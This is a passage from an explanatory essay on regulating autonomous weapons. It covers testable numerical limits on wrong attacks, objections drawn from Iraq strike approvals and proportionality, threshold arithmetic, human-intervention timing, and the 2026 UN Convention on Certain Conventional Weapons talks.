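The argument for a numerical limit is that reviewers could test a weapon against it. The Protocol requires states to review new weapons for legality, but a reviewer cannot run a trial that shows whether a machine respects "doubt". A reviewer could test whether a weapon stays within a limit of one wrong attack in 1,000, and two laboratories using the same images should reach the same verdict. After an attack, an investigator could also check whether the weapon's score had been above the limit.

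The rule would have to specify whether its limit applies per attack or per object seen, because the share of attacks that are wrong depends on how common targets are among the objects seen, as well as on the recognizer. A limit per attack protects civilians better, but it requires the commander to estimate that frequency.

One objection is that a permitted error rate becomes a quota. An army that fired 100,000 weapons under a 1 in 1,000 limit could treat 100 wrong attacks as normal. There is a precedent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he approved them all.

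Aviation permits a certain error rate without treating crashes as acceptable, partly because investigators examine each crash and airlines lose customers. Civilians in a war zone have neither protection. The objection that a permitted error rate would make wrong attacks seem acceptable is much weaker if the rate is used only to stop attacks. A weapon would have to halt if it failed the test, but passing would not establish whether the attack was lawful, and a wrong attack would still be investigated. It is doubtful that an army under pressure would keep to that distinction, since the Iraq threshold was also meant as a safeguard.

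A second objection is that distance is not enough to judge proportionality, which compares harm to civilians with military advantage. Distance captures only part of the harm. Where each person faces a 0.1% risk, a single farmer adds 0.001 to the expected casualties, and a market with 500 people adds 0.5. Distance also does not measure military advantage. A launcher about to fire and one that has run out of missiles look the same to a seeker, but destroying the second is worth much less.

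A numerical limit cannot replace a commander's judgment that an attack is proportionate, but it can be used to check the facts behind that judgment. Suppose a commander decides that an attack is proportionate provided nobody is within 50 m of the launcher. The weapon can halt if its sensor finds someone there, or if its last check for civilians has expired.

The third objection is that the certainty an attacker needs depends on the circumstances. Simple decision theory shows why. If hitting a real target is worth V and hitting a wrong one costs C on the same scale, an attack is worthwhile only when

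P(target is real) > C ÷ (C + V)

With C at 99 and V at 1, the attacker must be 99% certain. If the launcher is about to fire at a city and V rises to 10, 91% certainty is enough, so no single threshold suits both cases. The formula is also contentious because it weighs civilian lives against military gain on one scale, and many lawyers would deny that a greater gain can excuse weaker grounds for believing that a person is a combatant.

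Aviation sets a separate alert limit for each kind of approach. An armed force could likewise draw up a table with stricter limits near towns than in open desert, and forbid commanders to loosen them in flight. In unforeseen situations, which the table would not cover, the weapon should stop or request instructions.

Under the 2023 directive, senior Pentagon officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They would be the obvious people to set such a table in the United States, but they belong to the department that wants the weapons, whereas ICAO does not operate the airliners its standards cover.

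### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries favor binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose the proposed approach. Decisions need consensus, so any one country can block them. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, this will probably keep any deal close to what the least willing countries will accept.

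Stopping a weapon has been part of the discussion throughout. Draft texts in the expert group have proposed limits on target types and on the area and duration of an operation, as well as self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms for munitions. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked for human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. After the conference, it again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people.

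The terms "unpredictable" and "timely" would both need numerical limits before anyone could test a weapon against them. Under one definition, based on integrity bounds, a weapon is too unpredictable to use if its makers cannot state, at an agreed probability, how far from the aim point it may strike or how often it will attack the wrong object. A state that wanted to keep its weapons would probably resist this definition, because few target recognizers could meet it outside the conditions in which they were tested.

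What counts as "timely" depends on the weapon's speed. Suppose the link to the operator takes 2 seconds, the operator needs 10 seconds to look at a picture and decide, and the weapon needs 3 seconds to turn away. A munition flying at 50 m/s must then report its chosen target at least 750 m before impact, and a missile at 250 m/s must do so at least 3.75 km before. If the sensor cannot recognize a vehicle from that far away, the operator cannot intervene in time.
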